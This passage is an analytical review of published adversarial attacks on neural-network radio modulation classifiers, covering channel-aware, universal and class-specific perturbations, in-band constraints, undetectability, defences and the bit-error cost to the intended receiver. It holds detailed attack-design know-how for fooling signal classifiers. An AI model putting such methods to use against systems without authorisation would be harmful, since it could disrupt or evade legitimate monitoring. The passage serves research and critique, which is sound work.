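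Inversion wastes energy on weak samples. Suppose the attacker wants to push two samples equally, and the channel passes one at full amplitude and the other at a tenth. Inversion puts 99% of its energy into the weak sample, and only 2% of the transmitted energy arrives. MRPP puts 99% into the strong sample, and nearly all of that arrives. Its first-order effect on the loss is five times as large as inversion's.

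When $d$ follows the loss gradient, MRPP is the best small perturbation under an L2 limit, by the same reasoning that gave $\epsilon H^T g/\|H^T g\|_2$ for an attack through a known filter. Its name is slightly misleading, because an attacker who only wanted to maximise received power would put all the power into the single best sample. The channel preserves each sample's intended phase but changes the samples' relative sizes, so the MRPP perturbation as a whole points in a different direction, although Kim and colleagues write that its direction is unaffected.

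In a targeted attack, the attacker finds which wrong modulation takes the least power to reach, as Sadeghi and Larsson did, and transmits the perturbation for that modulation at full power. An untargeted attack only has to move the signal away from the true class. The attacker takes several gradient steps and transmits their sum.

Kim and colleagues plot classifier accuracy against PNR, the perturbation's power relative to the noise. Sadeghi and Larsson's 2018 attack, which ignores the channel, had little effect at low PNR. Targeted inversion was clearly weaker than targeted MRPP, and untargeted MRPP was the strongest attack across most power levels. MMSE worked better with $\gamma = 1.2$ than with $\gamma = 1$. An untargeted attack that didn't correct for the channel's phase did poorly.

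These rankings depend on an unusual channel model, in which the gain varies from sample to sample. If one gain applied to the whole recording, all three formulas would give the same perturbation once the attacker scaled it to full power. A real channel would be nearly constant within a recording. At eight million samples per second, a 128-sample recording lasts 16 microseconds, during which a receiver moving at 30 m/s changes the phase of a 2.4 GHz path by about 1.4 degrees.

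The model would also spread the perturbation outside SFAA's focus band. If the gains were independent for each sample and had random phases, the received perturbation would have a flat spectrum on average, with 76% of its energy outside the band. Ordinary multipath can't produce this leakage, so it would be an artifact of the model. The formulas fit real multipath better if $j$ counts frequencies instead of samples, because a multipath channel gives each frequency its own gain. An in-band attacker who knew the channel could apply the formulas directly to the frequency values.

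The simulated path loss is also severe. Kim and colleagues placed the attacker at ten times the reference distance and used a path-loss exponent of 2.7 to represent urban cellular radio. Engineers normally apply this exponent to power, which gives a loss of 27 dB, but the printed formula applies it to amplitude, which gives 54 dB. The comparison between attacks is therefore more informative than the absolute power levels.

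### Attacks with less information

Kim and colleagues then considered attackers with progressively less knowledge. An attacker that knows only the channel's distribution simulates many channels, computes a perturbation for each, and transmits the first principal component of these perturbations, which is the direction they have most in common.

In a Rayleigh channel, no fixed perturbation $\delta$ has a first-order effect on the average loss. To first order, the average change in the loss is $\mathrm{Re}\sum_j g_j^*\,\mathrm{E}[h_j]\,\delta_j$, and the average gain $\mathrm{E}[h_j]$ is zero because all phases are equally likely. A Rician channel has a nonzero average gain, so an attacker who knew the phase of the dominant path could exploit it.

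The universal version does not require knowing the signal. The attacker collects 40 arbitrary signals, computes a perturbation for each, and combines them into one using either principal components or a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress data into a few numbers and reconstruct it. The autoencoder worked better when the attacker knew the exact channel. This universal attack outperformed attacks in which the attacker knew the exact signal but only the channel's distribution, and at high PNR it even outperformed targeted inversion. Kim and colleagues conclude that knowing the channel helps the attacker more than knowing the signal, which agrees with the phase calculation.

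In the final version, the attacker knows the channel's distribution but neither the signal nor the target network. With a substitute network of the same design but different weights, the attack did about as well as one with limited channel information. When the substitute had an extra hidden layer, the attack at high PNR did only about as well as one that ignored the channel.

A real attacker may not be able to train a good substitute for the target network. In *Channel Effects on Surrogate Models of Adversarial Attacks against Wireless Signal Classifiers* (2020), Kim and colleagues had the attacker train on signals received at its own location, while the target had trained on signals received elsewhere. The task was to detect from only 16 I/Q samples whether another transmitter was active. The different channels gave the two networks different training data, which severely limited the attack.

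Bahramali and colleagues built the unknown phase into the design. They trained a network to generate universal perturbations and rotated each by a random angle $\theta$ during training:

$$\delta'_I = \delta_I\cos\theta - \delta_Q\sin\theta, \qquad \delta'_Q = \delta_Q\cos\theta + \delta_I\sin\theta.$$

On RML2016.10a at 10 dB, their perturbations reduced accuracy from 69% to 23%, even though the receiver tried to estimate and subtract them. A single fixed perturbation reduced it only to 67% because the receiver could learn and remove it. Not knowing the phase therefore doesn't rule out an attack. Since the first-order effect averages to zero, the damage must come from the curvature of the loss or the strength of the perturbation.

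A similar approach can handle timing shifts. Sadeghi and Larsson (2019), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks Against End-to-End Autoencoder Communication Systems*, attacked radios whose transmitter and receiver are neural networks trained together. They generated many perturbations, tested randomly shifted copies, and used the main direction of the most damaging ones as the final perturbation. At a PSR of −6 dB, it caused more decoding errors than Gaussian noise of equal power. Their channel had noise but no fading, and they warned that with Rayleigh fading the attacker would need an estimate of its channel to the receiver.

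### Several receivers and several antennas

When Kim and colleagues designed an attack for one of two receivers, it had no effect on the other. *DeepFIR* (2020) reports similar selectivity in radio fingerprinting, which identifies devices by their hardware imperfections. An impostor who copied a transmit filter tuned to another device's channel got no benefit from it.

Kim and colleagues' broadcast attack is meant to fool several receivers at once. One version designs a perturbation for each receiver and transmits a weighted sum. The other computes one direction from all the receivers' gradients:

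$$\delta \propto \sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i\, H_i^*\, \nabla L_i,$$

where $H_i$ is the channel to receiver $i$, $L_i$ is its classifier's loss for the target modulation, and $w_i$ is a weight. The attacker transmits the negative of this direction to lower those losses. With two receivers, the joint design was better at every power level. Equal weights worked best when the channels had the same distribution. When one had twice the fading variance of the other, the best weights were two thirds for the weaker channel and one third for the stronger.

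A perturbation aimed at several receivers must divide its power among them. If the best directions for $m$ equally good channels are unrelated, which is likely with 256 I/Q values, a joint perturbation has $1/\sqrt{m}$ of the first-order effect on each receiver that a separate attack of the same power would have. Matching the separate attack's effect would then require $m$ times the power.

Extra antennas can help the attacker. In *Adversarial Attacks with Multiple Antennas Against Deep Learning-Based Modulation Classifiers* (2020), Kim and colleagues found that splitting the power equally among independent attackers brought no benefit. The best method used one device with several antennas and sent each sample from whichever antenna had the strongest channel at that moment. In a real channel that is constant over the recording, this would amount to using one antenna throughout.

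Dividing power in proportion to the channel gains did no better than using a single antenna, but the printed weights may be the reason. They add up to one, while the transmitted power depends on their squares. Two equally good antennas therefore each transmit at half amplitude and together use only half the permitted power. If both push the classifier towards the same class, their combined first-order effect equals that of one antenna at full power. Using all the permitted power would increase this effect by 41%, while choosing the better of two independent Rayleigh gains for every sample would increase it by about 22%.

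### What the attacker has to know

| Attack | Assumed channel knowledge | Possible source |
|---|---|---|
| Inversion, MMSE and MRPP | Exact gain for every sample | Recent transmissions or feedback from the receiver |
| Universal, known channel | Exact gain for every sample | Recent transmissions or feedback from the receiver |
| Universal, unknown channel | Type and strength of fading | Measurements in similar surroundings |
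| Broadcast | Exact gains to all the receivers | Transmissions or feedback from each of them |

An attacker can plausibly know the exact channel only if the target also transmits. If the target transmits on the frequency the attacker uses, the attacker can estimate the channel from the signal it receives, because radio paths are the same in both directions. The attacker still has to calibrate its hardware and repeat the measurement before the phase drifts. The channel's statistical distribution is much easier to learn, but it doesn't provide the phase that the strongest attacks require.

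### A defence and tests of the attacks

Kim and colleagues propose randomized smoothing as a defence because it requires no knowledge of the attack. They first trained the classifier on ten noisy copies of every example. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 or 0.005 improved accuracy at all perturbation strengths, while 0.01 improved it against strong perturbations but reduced it against weak ones. Part of the gain may be unrelated to attacks. The network has more weights than training examples, so Kim and colleagues expected additional noisy examples to improve it anyway.

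During use, the receiver classifies 20 noisy copies of the signal and answers only if a statistical test with 95% confidence supports the most common label. When two labels compete, the most common one needs at least 15 votes. In one example, an attacked 64QAM signal received 14 votes for 64QAM and 6 for 16QAM, so the receiver abstained. In another, all 20 votes were correct.

Such a vote guarantees little about stronger perturbations. By the certified-radius formula for randomized smoothing, 20 matching answers under noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 protect the label only against further changes with an L2 norm of up to about 0.001. Given the signal norms estimated for the FRS experiments, a change of that size has at most about 1/6,000 of the signal's energy.

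All of Kim and colleagues' modulation results come from simulations. *Evolutionary-based Transfer Learning for Physical Attack on End-to-End Autoencoder Communications* (2026) simulates a wider range of conditions, including Rayleigh and Rician fading, errors in the channel estimate, and frequency and timing offsets. It subtracts the errors that each channel causes without an attack to isolate the perturbation's effect. The attack weakened but still caused additional errors. But the target was an autoencoder radio, and the study doesn't include a hardware test.

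*Real-time Over-the-air Adversarial Perturbations for Digital Communications using Deep Neural Networks* (Sandler, Relich and colleagues, 2022) tested modulation classifiers with real transmissions between software-defined radios. Its perturbations depended on the modulation class but not on the particular signal or its timing. The paper reports that they worked over the air, including when a device other than the communicating radio transmitted them. Zhang and colleagues' CrCu-SFAA also computes perturbations for each class in advance, but keeps them in band and trains them on simulated channels.

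## Ready-made perturbations for each modulation class

An attack that fits its perturbation to a particular signal must compute it before that signal goes out. At eight million samples per second, a processor handling 128-sample recordings one at a time would have 16 microseconds for each. That leaves 1.6 microseconds per step for ten-step PGD and 0.16 for SFAA. Sandler and colleagues, who tested attacks on real radios, rejected PGD for live use because of this time limit.

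More hardware could process many recordings in parallel, but Alice would still have to wait for all 128 samples before starting the first pass, and the passes must run one after another. She can do this work in advance if her message is a finished file, but not if she is in a live conversation.

The alternative is to compute the perturbation before there is a signal. A UAP does this with one perturbation for everything. A class-universal attack instead prepares a perturbation, or a set of them, for each modulation type. For class $y$, Alice looks for a $\delta_y$ such that

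$$f\big(h(x+\delta_y)\big) \neq y \quad \text{for most signals } x \text{ of class } y,$$

where $f$ is Eve's classifier and $h$ is the channel. Alice can use such a perturbation because she chose the modulation herself. While transmitting, she only has to add stored numbers to her samples, and when she changes modulation she loads a different set. A third party would first have to identify the modulation or fall back on a UAP.

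Knowing the class makes the attack easier. If a UAP pushed every signal towards 64QAM, the classifier would still label actual 64QAM signals correctly. In a balanced test with eight modulations, those signals alone would leave accuracy at 12.5%. With a separate perturbation for each class, Alice can push 64QAM signals towards a different class.

The idea predates CrCu-SFAA, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2024. Sandler and colleagues used it in 2022, and *Intra-Class Universal Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning-Based Modulation Classifiers* (Li, Liao and colleagues, 2023) proposed another such attack to protect against eavesdropping.

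### What a fixed perturbation gives up

A perturbation that ignores the transmitted symbols has a handicap that follows from the symmetry of the signals. Inverting a waveform, so that $x$ becomes $-x$, only shifts its phase by half a cycle, and a good classifier should give both versions the same answer. The loss is then the same for both, and the gradients are opposite: $g(-x) = -g(x)$. In phase-shift, QAM and PAM signals, $-x$ is also exactly as likely as $x$. For BPSK, it is the signal that Alice would send if every bit were flipped. The average first-order effect of a fixed $\delta$ on the class is therefore

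$$\mathrm{E}[\Delta L] \approx \mathrm{E}_{x \in y}\big[g(x)\big]^{T}\delta = 0.$$

A weak fixed perturbation therefore raises the loss for some signals and lowers it equally for others. To raise the average loss, the perturbation must be strong enough for the curvature of the loss to matter, or the classifier must treat $x$ and $-x$ differently. PGD avoids this problem by computing a new direction for every signal.

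The argument also applies to UAPs. It may explain why Sadeghi and Larsson could build theirs from the principal component of many gradient directions, since a principal component is an axis with no preferred sign.

Sandler and colleagues found a related weakness when they added Gaussian noise to signals after the perturbation. With enough noise, the universal and class-specific perturbations lowered accuracy no more than the noise alone did. PGD still worked when the noise was as strong as the perturbation.

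### How CrCu-SFAA makes its perturbations

The attack trains a generator, a network that turns Gaussian noise and a class label into a perturbation. Deconvolutional layers enlarge this input step by step to the size of a recording, which has 128 I values and 128 Q values.

To keep the perturbation in band, the attack next applies a Fourier transform to the generator's output, sets the out-of-band frequency values to zero, and converts the rest back into a waveform with an inverse transform. It then clips the waveform to keep it within the strength limit. SFAA adjusts the frequency values directly, whereas CrCu-SFAA adjusts the weights of a network and filters its output.

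During training, the attack adds the perturbation to a signal of the chosen class and passes the sum through a simulated channel, which covers everything from where the perturbation enters Alice's transmitter to Eve's sampling. A classifier then processes the result. Backpropagation runs from the classifier's output through the channel, the clipping and the two transforms to the generator, and only the generator's weights change. Each batch mixes modulation types at random so that the generator doesn't work better on some types than others.

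The loss has two terms:

$$L = (1-\rho)\,L_f + \rho\,L_d, \qquad L_f = -\log_{10}(1-q_y),$$

$$L_d = \frac{\left|\sum_n \delta_I[n]\right| + \left|\sum_n \delta_Q[n]\right|}{2N}.$$

In these formulas, $q_y$ is the classifier's confidence in the true modulation, $\delta_I$ and $\delta_Q$ are the in-phase and quadrature parts of the perturbation, and $N$ is its length. Zhang and colleagues set $\rho$ to 0.5, which gives the terms equal weight. The first term, $L_f$, is SFAA's loss without the small constant.

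The stated purpose of $L_d$ is to bring the perturbation's average absolute value close to zero, so that it hardly changes the signal's energy distribution. The printed formula, however, adds up the values before taking the absolute value, so positive and negative values cancel. A sine wave that completes whole cycles within the recording gives $L_d = 0$ however strong it is. The formula's two sums are the real and imaginary parts of the perturbation's spectrum at the carrier frequency, so $L_d$ penalises only a spike there. This leaves clipping as the only limit on the perturbation's strength.

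The second term also has little influence early in training. With a strength limit of 0.1, $L_d$ can't exceed 0.1, and $L_f$ falls that low only once the attack works.

Zhang and colleagues trained the generator with Adam, a standard optimisation algorithm. The learning rate began at 0.01 and halved every two epochs (passes through the training data), so the rates add up to the equivalent of at most four epochs at the initial rate, however long training continues.

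### A generator without a discriminator

Zhang and colleagues say they used the framework of generative adversarial networks (GANs). A GAN trains a generator and a discriminator against each other, and the discriminator learns to tell the generator's output from real examples. The training they describe has no discriminator, and the classifier's weights stay fixed, so only the generator is trained.

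This training does not teach the generator to make perturbations that resemble channel noise, or altered signals that resemble normal ones, so any concealment must come from the in-band restriction and the strength limit. The loss also does not reward variety. The random input allows the generator to produce many perturbations for each class, but it could learn to ignore that input and produce nearly the same waveform every time.

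*Wireless Universal Adversarial Attack and Defense for Deep Learning-Based Modulation Classification* uses a conditional GAN to enlarge the training data for a black-box universal attack.

### Results against one classifier

After training, CrCu-SFAA needs one forward pass and no backward pass to produce a perturbation. Alice can run it in advance and store the results. A library of 1,000 perturbations for each of eight modulations would contain about two million numbers, or 8 MB at four bytes each.

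Zhang and colleagues tested the attack against DeepModNet on their simulated dataset, which has the eight digital modulations of RML2016.10a at the same 20 noise levels. They gave the attack the same strength limit as FGSM, PGD and UAP, and added all four perturbations at the transmitter.

CrCu-SFAA lowered accuracy more than UAP but less than FGSM and PGD. Below an SNR of about −8 dB, the effects of the channel overwhelmed those of all four attacks, and their results differed little. At −8 dB the noise has more than six times the signal's power, so Alice has little need for an attack below that level.

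The CrCu-SFAA, UAP and PGD perturbations had similar energy relative to the signal, so the comparison among them was fair in that respect. FGSM's perturbation had considerably more, so part of FGSM's lead may have come from strength. Unlike UAP, CrCu-SFAA used knowledge of the class, training through the channel and a generator, so its lead over UAP doesn't show which of these helped. Knowledge of the class may account for much of it, since Sandler and colleagues also found class-specific perturbations more effective than universal ones, without a generator or an in-band restriction. Zhang and colleagues don't test a class-specific UAP.

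They don't report how well the stored perturbations work against an unfamiliar network either. They describe no substitute for DeepModNet, so the test appears to assume that Alice knows Eve's classifier. Their receiver-side experiments give some reason to think the perturbations would still help Alice if she didn't, since UAP lost less of its effect on an unseen network than the other attacks did. An obvious next step would be to use several substitute networks with CrCu-SFAA, as Meta-SFAA does.

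The perturbations had an average OBER of −10.97 dB, which means about 8% of their energy lay out of band. The share was at least 44% for the other three attacks and 1.7% for SFAA in the receiver-side test.

The leak must come from clipping, the only step after the out-of-band values become zero. If the waveform before clipping resembled Gaussian noise spread evenly over the band, a share of 8% would mean clipping at about 0.55 times the root-mean-square value, which would affect nearly 60% of the I and Q values. That fits poorly with Zhang and colleagues' description of the values as widely distributed within the limit, so the real waveforms may not resemble Gaussian noise. Still, a generator with no penalty on large outputs could easily learn to produce waveforms that are heavily clipped. A loss term that actually measured the perturbation's strength should reduce the leak.

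### How far the channel robustness goes

The attack's "channel-robust" label is based on one set of channel parameters. The simulated channel is Rician with a K-factor of 10, and the indirect path arrives 0.3 microseconds (2.4 samples) late. The largest frequency shift is 2 Hz, which corresponds to movement at about 2 m/s at the 300 MHz carrier frequency.

This channel is mild. A reflection of average strength can shift the phase of any frequency by at most about 18 degrees, and the 2 Hz shift rotates the signal's phase by only a hundredth of a degree during a recording. Over 1,000 consecutive recordings, the direct path's phase would change by about 12 degrees. Unless the simulation started different groups of examples at different phases, the generator would have trained on only a small part of the possible range of phases.

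The ranking of the attacks also suggests that the channel did little damage to the perturbations. Zhang and colleagues reused the receiver-side settings for FGSM and PGD and describe no adjustment for the channel, yet both outperformed the attack designed to withstand it. If the channel had badly damaged perturbations not designed for it, the ranking would probably have changed.

Training through random channels is sensible, but Zhang and colleagues acknowledge its limit in their conclusion. They call it "a passive training method" because the generator learns from a channel model and has no explicit channel information. The experiment supports only the claim that the perturbations work over random examples of the kind of channel used to train them, which is narrower than the name implies.

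To support the broader claim, a test would have to freeze the generator and change the channel. It could remove the direct path, lengthen the delays, add more reflections, and vary the phase, frequency offset and starting sample. The attack would still have to lower accuracy by about as much as before. Eve's classifier would also need to recognise clean signals well in every new channel, or errors caused by an unfamiliar channel could look like a successful attack. Measuring accuracy on unperturbed signals and on signals with equally strong random noise would separate the attack's effect from the effects of the channel and the added noise power.

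A second generator, trained the same way but without the channel, would show whether channel training improves robustness. If both generators did equally well on new channels, the robustness would have come from something else, such as the perturbation's strength or its independence of the individual signal.

Stored perturbations pose a practical problem because Eve's recording can start at any sample. Alice transmits continuously, placing one 128-sample block after another, so the recording will usually contain the end of one block and the beginning of the next. If Alice repeats the same block, the joins are smooth because the inverse Fourier transform produces a periodic waveform, but if she switches between blocks, the waveform jumps at each join and some energy leaks out of band.

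### Class-specific perturbations on real radios

Sandler and colleagues' experiment is the closest real-world counterpart to CrCu-SFAA. They wanted communication systems to avoid jammers and interceptors that act only after recognising a particular modulation. Their main classifier was a residual network trained on a RadioML dataset with 24 modulations and 1,024 samples per signal. It reached 82.5% accuracy at SNRs above 10 dB.

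They built a universal perturbation by computing a PGD perturbation for each of a random set of training signals and summing them within an L2 limit. For a class-specific perturbation, they used only signals of one modulation. They rotated the signal by a random phase before each step, which they report was crucial for the attack to work on a physical channel. The classifier's training also included random rotations over the full circle, which proved particularly important for recognising received signals. The published description of CrCu-SFAA includes no such step apart from the simulated channel itself.

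In simulation, the class-specific attack beat even PGD at low strengths. The best per-signal attack must do at least as well as the class-specific one, since it could use the same perturbation. The 50-step PGD in this comparison therefore missed better solutions, and its results understate what a per-signal attack can do.

The researchers used two software-defined radios for the transmissions, which generate and process signals mostly in software. The radios operated at 5 GHz with a 10 MHz bandwidth, at distances from 4 to 16 feet (1.2 to 4.9 m). Most tests had a clear line of sight, but one at 16 feet did not. A cable synchronised the radios' clocks to eliminate carrier frequency offset.

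Moving from simulation to a real link of 4 feet lowered accuracy by 5.4% on clean signals and 3.7% on attacked ones. Quadrupling the distance changed both accuracies by less than 1%, although the received signal weakened by 11.8 dB. The expected loss in free space is 12 dB, so the link behaved almost like a single direct path. The result shows that precomputed perturbations still work on real radio hardware, but it provides much less evidence about strong multipath.

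The researchers also made a second dataset with known bits, so that they could decode the received signals as well as classify them. Without an attack, the classifier recognised more than 99% of these signals. The researchers transmitted the signals with perturbations 14 dB weaker than the signal, or 4% of its power. The perturbations lowered accuracy substantially, but Gaussian noise of the same strength did not, and neither did a control made by randomly shuffling the perturbations' values. Bob's BER was less than 1% higher with the perturbations than with equally strong noise.

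The researchers also tried what they call smart jamming, in which a separate device transmits the perturbation. One radio sent and received the communication signals through two antennas while the other broadcast the perturbation with random delays. The attack became only moderately less effective. In the field, the two devices' oscillators would also drift apart, which the shared clock prevented in the general set-up.

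None of these perturbations was restricted to the signal's band. The researchers' own signals had four samples per symbol, which leaves plenty of spectrum outside the band, and they didn't test a receiver that filtered out that spectrum. Such a filter might remove some of the effect they measured over the air.

### A generator that has to look like noise

Bahramali and colleagues also trained a generator, but for a third party that knows neither the signal nor its modulation. Its only input is a random trigger. For modulation classifiers, the generator is a fully connected network with hidden layers of 5,000 and 1,000 units. It took five seconds to train. It produced a perturbation in 0.23 microseconds on average, a small fraction of the 16 microseconds available at 8 MHz. That average probably comes from computing many perturbations at once, since each requires calculations with 6.5 million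 weights.

They enforce the strength limit differently from CrCu-SFAA. If a perturbation $\delta$ has more energy than the limit $p$, they replace it with

$$\delta' = \sqrt{p}\,\frac{\delta}{\|\delta\|_2}.$$

This shrinks the whole waveform without changing its shape, so it couldn't push energy out of band as clipping does. CrCu-SFAA could adopt this rule if Alice cared more about total power than about the largest single value.

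Unlike CrCu-SFAA, this attack can include a true discriminator. The discriminator, a network with one hidden layer of 50 units, learns to distinguish perturbations from Gaussian noise, while the generator learns to fool both the discriminator and the target classifier. Bahramali and colleagues measured the discriminator's performance with the F1 score, which combines the share of perturbations it detects with the share of its detections that are correct. They treat a score of 0.5 as random guessing.

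| Weight of the undetectability term | F1 score of the discriminator | Effect on the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | Full strength |
| 50 | 0.61 | Slightly weaker |
| 500 | 0.53 | Much weaker, but still significant |

They conclude that an attacker can make an attack very hard to detect while losing little of its effectiveness. But the small loss is in the middle row, where the discriminator still did better than guessing. They ran the test on an autoencoder radio at a PSR of −6 dB and didn't repeat it for modulation classifiers.

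When a signal is oversampled, making the perturbation look like white noise conflicts with keeping it in band, because a perturbation that fully matched white Gaussian noise would lose most of its energy in Eve's filter. An attacker has to either decide whether Eve is more likely to examine the sample statistics or to filter the signal, or train the perturbation against noise limited to the signal's band.

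A further constraint rewards distance between successive perturbations, and the experiments suggest that CrCu-SFAA might need one. Bahramali and colleagues had the defender send 10,000 known pilot signals, subtract them from what arrived, and average the remainders. Without the distance constraint, the generator's outputs were so similar that subtracting this average weakened the attack, but the defence no longer worked once the constraint was added.

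Eve might be able to recover the perturbation even though she has no pilot signals. If Alice repeated one perturbation block, Eve could correct the frequency offset and then average consecutive stretches of the received signal, each as long as the block. The random symbols would cancel and the perturbation would remain. With a PSR of −10 dB, averaging 1,000 stretches would leave the message about 20 dB weaker than the perturbation, and collecting them would take only 16 milliseconds.

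Against an undefended modulation classifier, the generator was hardly better than a single fixed perturbation. Its advantage appeared when the receiver tried to remove the attack. In the test that ended at 23% accuracy, the receiver had trained its own copy of the generator and subtracted that copy's outputs. Bahramali and colleagues found that this worked worse than no defence, presumably because subtracting an unrelated perturbation adds a second one. The receiver's own defence therefore caused part of the fall from 69% to 23%.

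They also dismiss randomized smoothing because the classifier abstained too often. With 20 noisy copies and a noise level of 0.001, it answered for 47% of the attacked signals and was right in 82% of those cases. Abstaining that often is a serious problem for a receiver that has to decode every signal, but an eavesdropper like Eve can wait for another recording, since Alice rarely changes her modulation.

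When Bahramali and colleagues trained the generator on a substitute network, the attack was only slightly weaker. They evaluated the attack mainly with simulations and radio datasets, and left tests on actual wireless systems to future work.

Nobody appears to have tested a spectrum-focused attack over the air. Zhang and colleagues only simulated the channel for CrCu-SFAA, and the tests in *Dual-Domain Constraints* were receiver-side. The tests of UAP-FD, the frequency-limited attack from *Universal Attack Against Automatic Modulation Classification DNNs Under Frequency and Data Constraints*, came closer because they used recordings of real signals, but they added the perturbations after transmission. Sandler and colleagues' equipment would be enough for a first test. Alice's radio would add stored CrCu-SFAA perturbations to live signals, and Eve's receiver would filter the signals it picked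 up before classifying them.

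## Detection, power and the cost to the intended receiver

Zhang and colleagues conclude that keeping a perturbation in band improves both its concealment and the quality of the altered signal. Concealment here can mean that the perturbation doesn't stand out on a spectrum display, doesn't trigger a statistical test at Eve's receiver, or doesn't stop Bob from decoding the message. An attack can meet one of these criteria and fail the others.

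Suppose Alice adds a strong tone 3 MHz above the carrier. Anyone with a spectrum display will notice it, but Bob's filter removes it and he decodes the message as before. If she spreads the same energy over the signal's band instead, the signal hides it on the display, but it reaches Bob's decoder. *Adversarial Examples in RF Deep Learning* (Kokalj-Filipovic and Miller, 2019) calls a perturbation imperceptible if the receiver can remove it, through filtering or error correction, and keep the bit error rate close to normal. The tone is imperceptible by that definition, but it gets the worst possible OBER score.

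A low OBER doesn't guarantee an inconspicuous spectrum either, because OBER doesn't measure how energy is distributed within the band. Zhang and colleagues saw dense peaks in the spectra of both UAP and CrCu-SFAA. The peaks would be sharpest if Alice repeated one stored block of 128 samples, since all its in-band energy would fall on 31 lines, 62.5 kHz apart. At a PSR of −10 dB, each line would have about 0.3% of the signal's power, while the signal has about 0.1% of its power in each kilohertz. On a display that resolves 1 kHz, the lines would be about three times as strong as the signal around them.

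### Fitting difference and the shared amplitude limit

Zhang and colleagues measure the quality of an altered signal $x'$ by its fitting difference from the original $x$. With $\bar{x}$ as the original's average value and $\delta = x' - x$, the fitting difference (FD) is

$$\mathrm{FD} = \frac{\sum_n |\delta[n]|^2}{\sum_n |x[n]-\bar{x}|^2}.$$

Apart from the subtracted average, the fitting difference is the PSR expressed as a plain ratio instead of in decibels. It depends on the perturbation's energy, not its shape, so a smooth perturbation and a jagged one of equal energy get the same score.

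The measured fitting differences therefore follow the attacks' energies: SFAA's was close to half of FGSM's at the receiver, and CrCu-SFAA's was nearly equal to PGD's and UAP's at the transmitter. Zhang and colleagues attribute their attacks' low values to concentrating energy at low frequencies, which they say wastes little of it.

A simpler explanation is that the shared amplitude limit of 0.1 caps each I and Q value but not the total power. FGSM puts every value at the cap, but a smooth waveform has to pass through the values in between. A sine wave that peaks at the cap has half the energy of a square wave at the cap, which is about the difference between SFAA and FGSM. SFAA's low fitting difference therefore means that it added less energy. The comparison doesn't establish that in-band energy distorts a signal less than the same amount of out-of-band energy.

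### Do high frequencies cause the bit errors?

In the receiver-side test, Zhang and colleagues found that SFAA caused a significantly lower bit error rate (BER, the share of bits decoded wrongly) than FGSM, PGD and UAP, which had similar BERs. At the transmitter, all four attacks had a very small and very similar effect, which the channel noise partly masked. Zhang and colleagues suggest that high frequencies may be the main cause of the errors at the receiver, and they attribute SFAA's lower BER to its suppression of those frequencies.

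The receiver-side bit error rate (BER) has little to do with Bob, because in the assumed scenario a virus adds that perturbation on Eve's machine and Bob never receives it. Any bit errors would hinder Eve's decoding, so Alice would want more of them.

The explanation also conflicts with how Bob would normally decode. A matched filter multiplies the received waveform by the shape of the transmitted pulse and adds up the products, which gives one number per symbol. For a pulse $p$ and eight samples per symbol, the perturbation changes the number for symbol $k$ by

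$$z_k = \sum_n p^*[n-8k]\,\delta[n].$$

In the frequency domain, this sum multiplies the perturbation by the pulse at each frequency, so the perturbation has no effect on the decision where the pulse has no energy. With an excess bandwidth of 0.35, the pulse ends at 0.675 MHz, so any part of the perturbation outside SFAA's focus band does not affect the decision.

The table gives estimates of the perturbation energy that would reach Bob's decisions, with FGSM's total energy set to 1. The estimates assume that in-band energy is spread evenly over the 31 values and that 22% of FGSM's energy is out of band, the lowest share consistent with the reported OBER.

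| Comparison | FGSM, before and after filter | SFAA, before and after filter |
|---|---|---|
| Equal maximum amplitude | 1.00 and 0.40 | 0.50 and 0.25 |
| Equal power | 1.00 and 0.40 | 1.00 and 0.51 |

At equal amplitude, SFAA should cause fewer bit errors because it is weaker, but at equal power it should cause more. The harm would be greatest for dense constellations. Suppose Alice sends 16QAM, the PSR is −10 dB, and the perturbation acts like Gaussian noise. Bob would misread about 0.002% of bits if the perturbation's energy covered the whole recorded spectrum, and nearly 2% if it covered only SFAA's band.

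One result does favour Zhang and colleagues' explanation. FGSM perturbations had more energy than PGD and UAP perturbations, yet all three attacks produced similar BERs, which would be surprising if energy alone determined the errors. If the decoder had no matched filter, out-of-band energy could have contributed to the errors. Zhang and colleagues don't specify the filter or the modulations used for their BER curves.

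The transmitter-side test suggests that high frequencies are not the main cause of bit errors. The CrCu-SFAA, PGD and UAP perturbations had similar energy in that test, but only 8% of CrCu-SFAA's energy was out of band, compared with at least 44% for the other two. Even so, CrCu-SFAA did not have a lower BER. Channel noise may have hidden a difference in either direction.

An equal-power comparison would settle the matter. The experimenter would scale the finished perturbations to the same PSR, add them to signals with known bits, and decode the results with and without a matched filter. Adding the in-band and out-of-band parts of each FGSM perturbation separately would show which part causes the errors. White noise and in-band noise of the same power would serve as controls. The test should also record Eve's accuracy, because Alice needs to know how many bits Bob loses for a given fall in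 that accuracy.

### Attacks that limit Bob's errors

Hameed, György and Gündüz built Bob's error rate into the attack in *The Best Defense Is a Good Offense*. Alice protects her bits with an error-correcting code that sends three bits for every two of data, and Bob decodes without knowing about the perturbation. After adding the perturbation, Alice scales the signal back to its original power, so the perturbation leaves less power for the message.

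Their basic attack applies PGD to the signal before transmission, without accounting for the effect on Bob. The perturbation had about 7% of the signal's energy, a PSR of −11.5 dB. At an SNR of 20 dB, Eve's average accuracy over eight digital modulations fell from 87% to 33%. Random noise with the same energy barely changed her accuracy. The attack's effect varied greatly by modulation. Her accuracy fell from 99.6% to 7% on QPSK, but only from 100% to 96.3% on CPFSK.

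The error rate of Bob, the intended receiver, also depended on the modulation. With BPSK, QPSK, GFSK and CPFSK, he had no errors after decoding in a test at 10 dB, even when the perturbation had 28% of the signal's energy. With 64QAM, his error rate rose sharply, and a better signal didn't bring it back to normal.

To spare Bob, Hameed and colleagues tried subtracting his error rate, multiplied by a weight $\lambda$, from the loss that the attack maximises. The error rate has no useful gradient, since a tiny change to the signal usually flips no bits. They therefore estimated one by trial. They shifted the signal $y$ slightly along a random direction $r_k$, first forwards and then backwards, and compared the resulting error rates $e$:

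$$\nabla e \approx \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{e(y+\eta r_k) - e(y-\eta r_k)}{2\eta}\, r_k.$$

With $K = 400$ directions, each attack step required 800 decoding runs. Decoding 100 blocks at a time kept this manageable, but it means Alice would have to hold back 100 blocks before sending any of them.

Another version, which has no weight to tune, removes from the attack gradient the component along the gradient of Bob's error rate, so each step should leave his error rate roughly unchanged. Above 12 dB, both versions fooled Eve about as well as the basic attack did and gave Bob a much lower error rate. With a large $\lambda$, his error rate for 64QAM was no higher than with random noise of the same size, but still well above that of an unperturbed signal.

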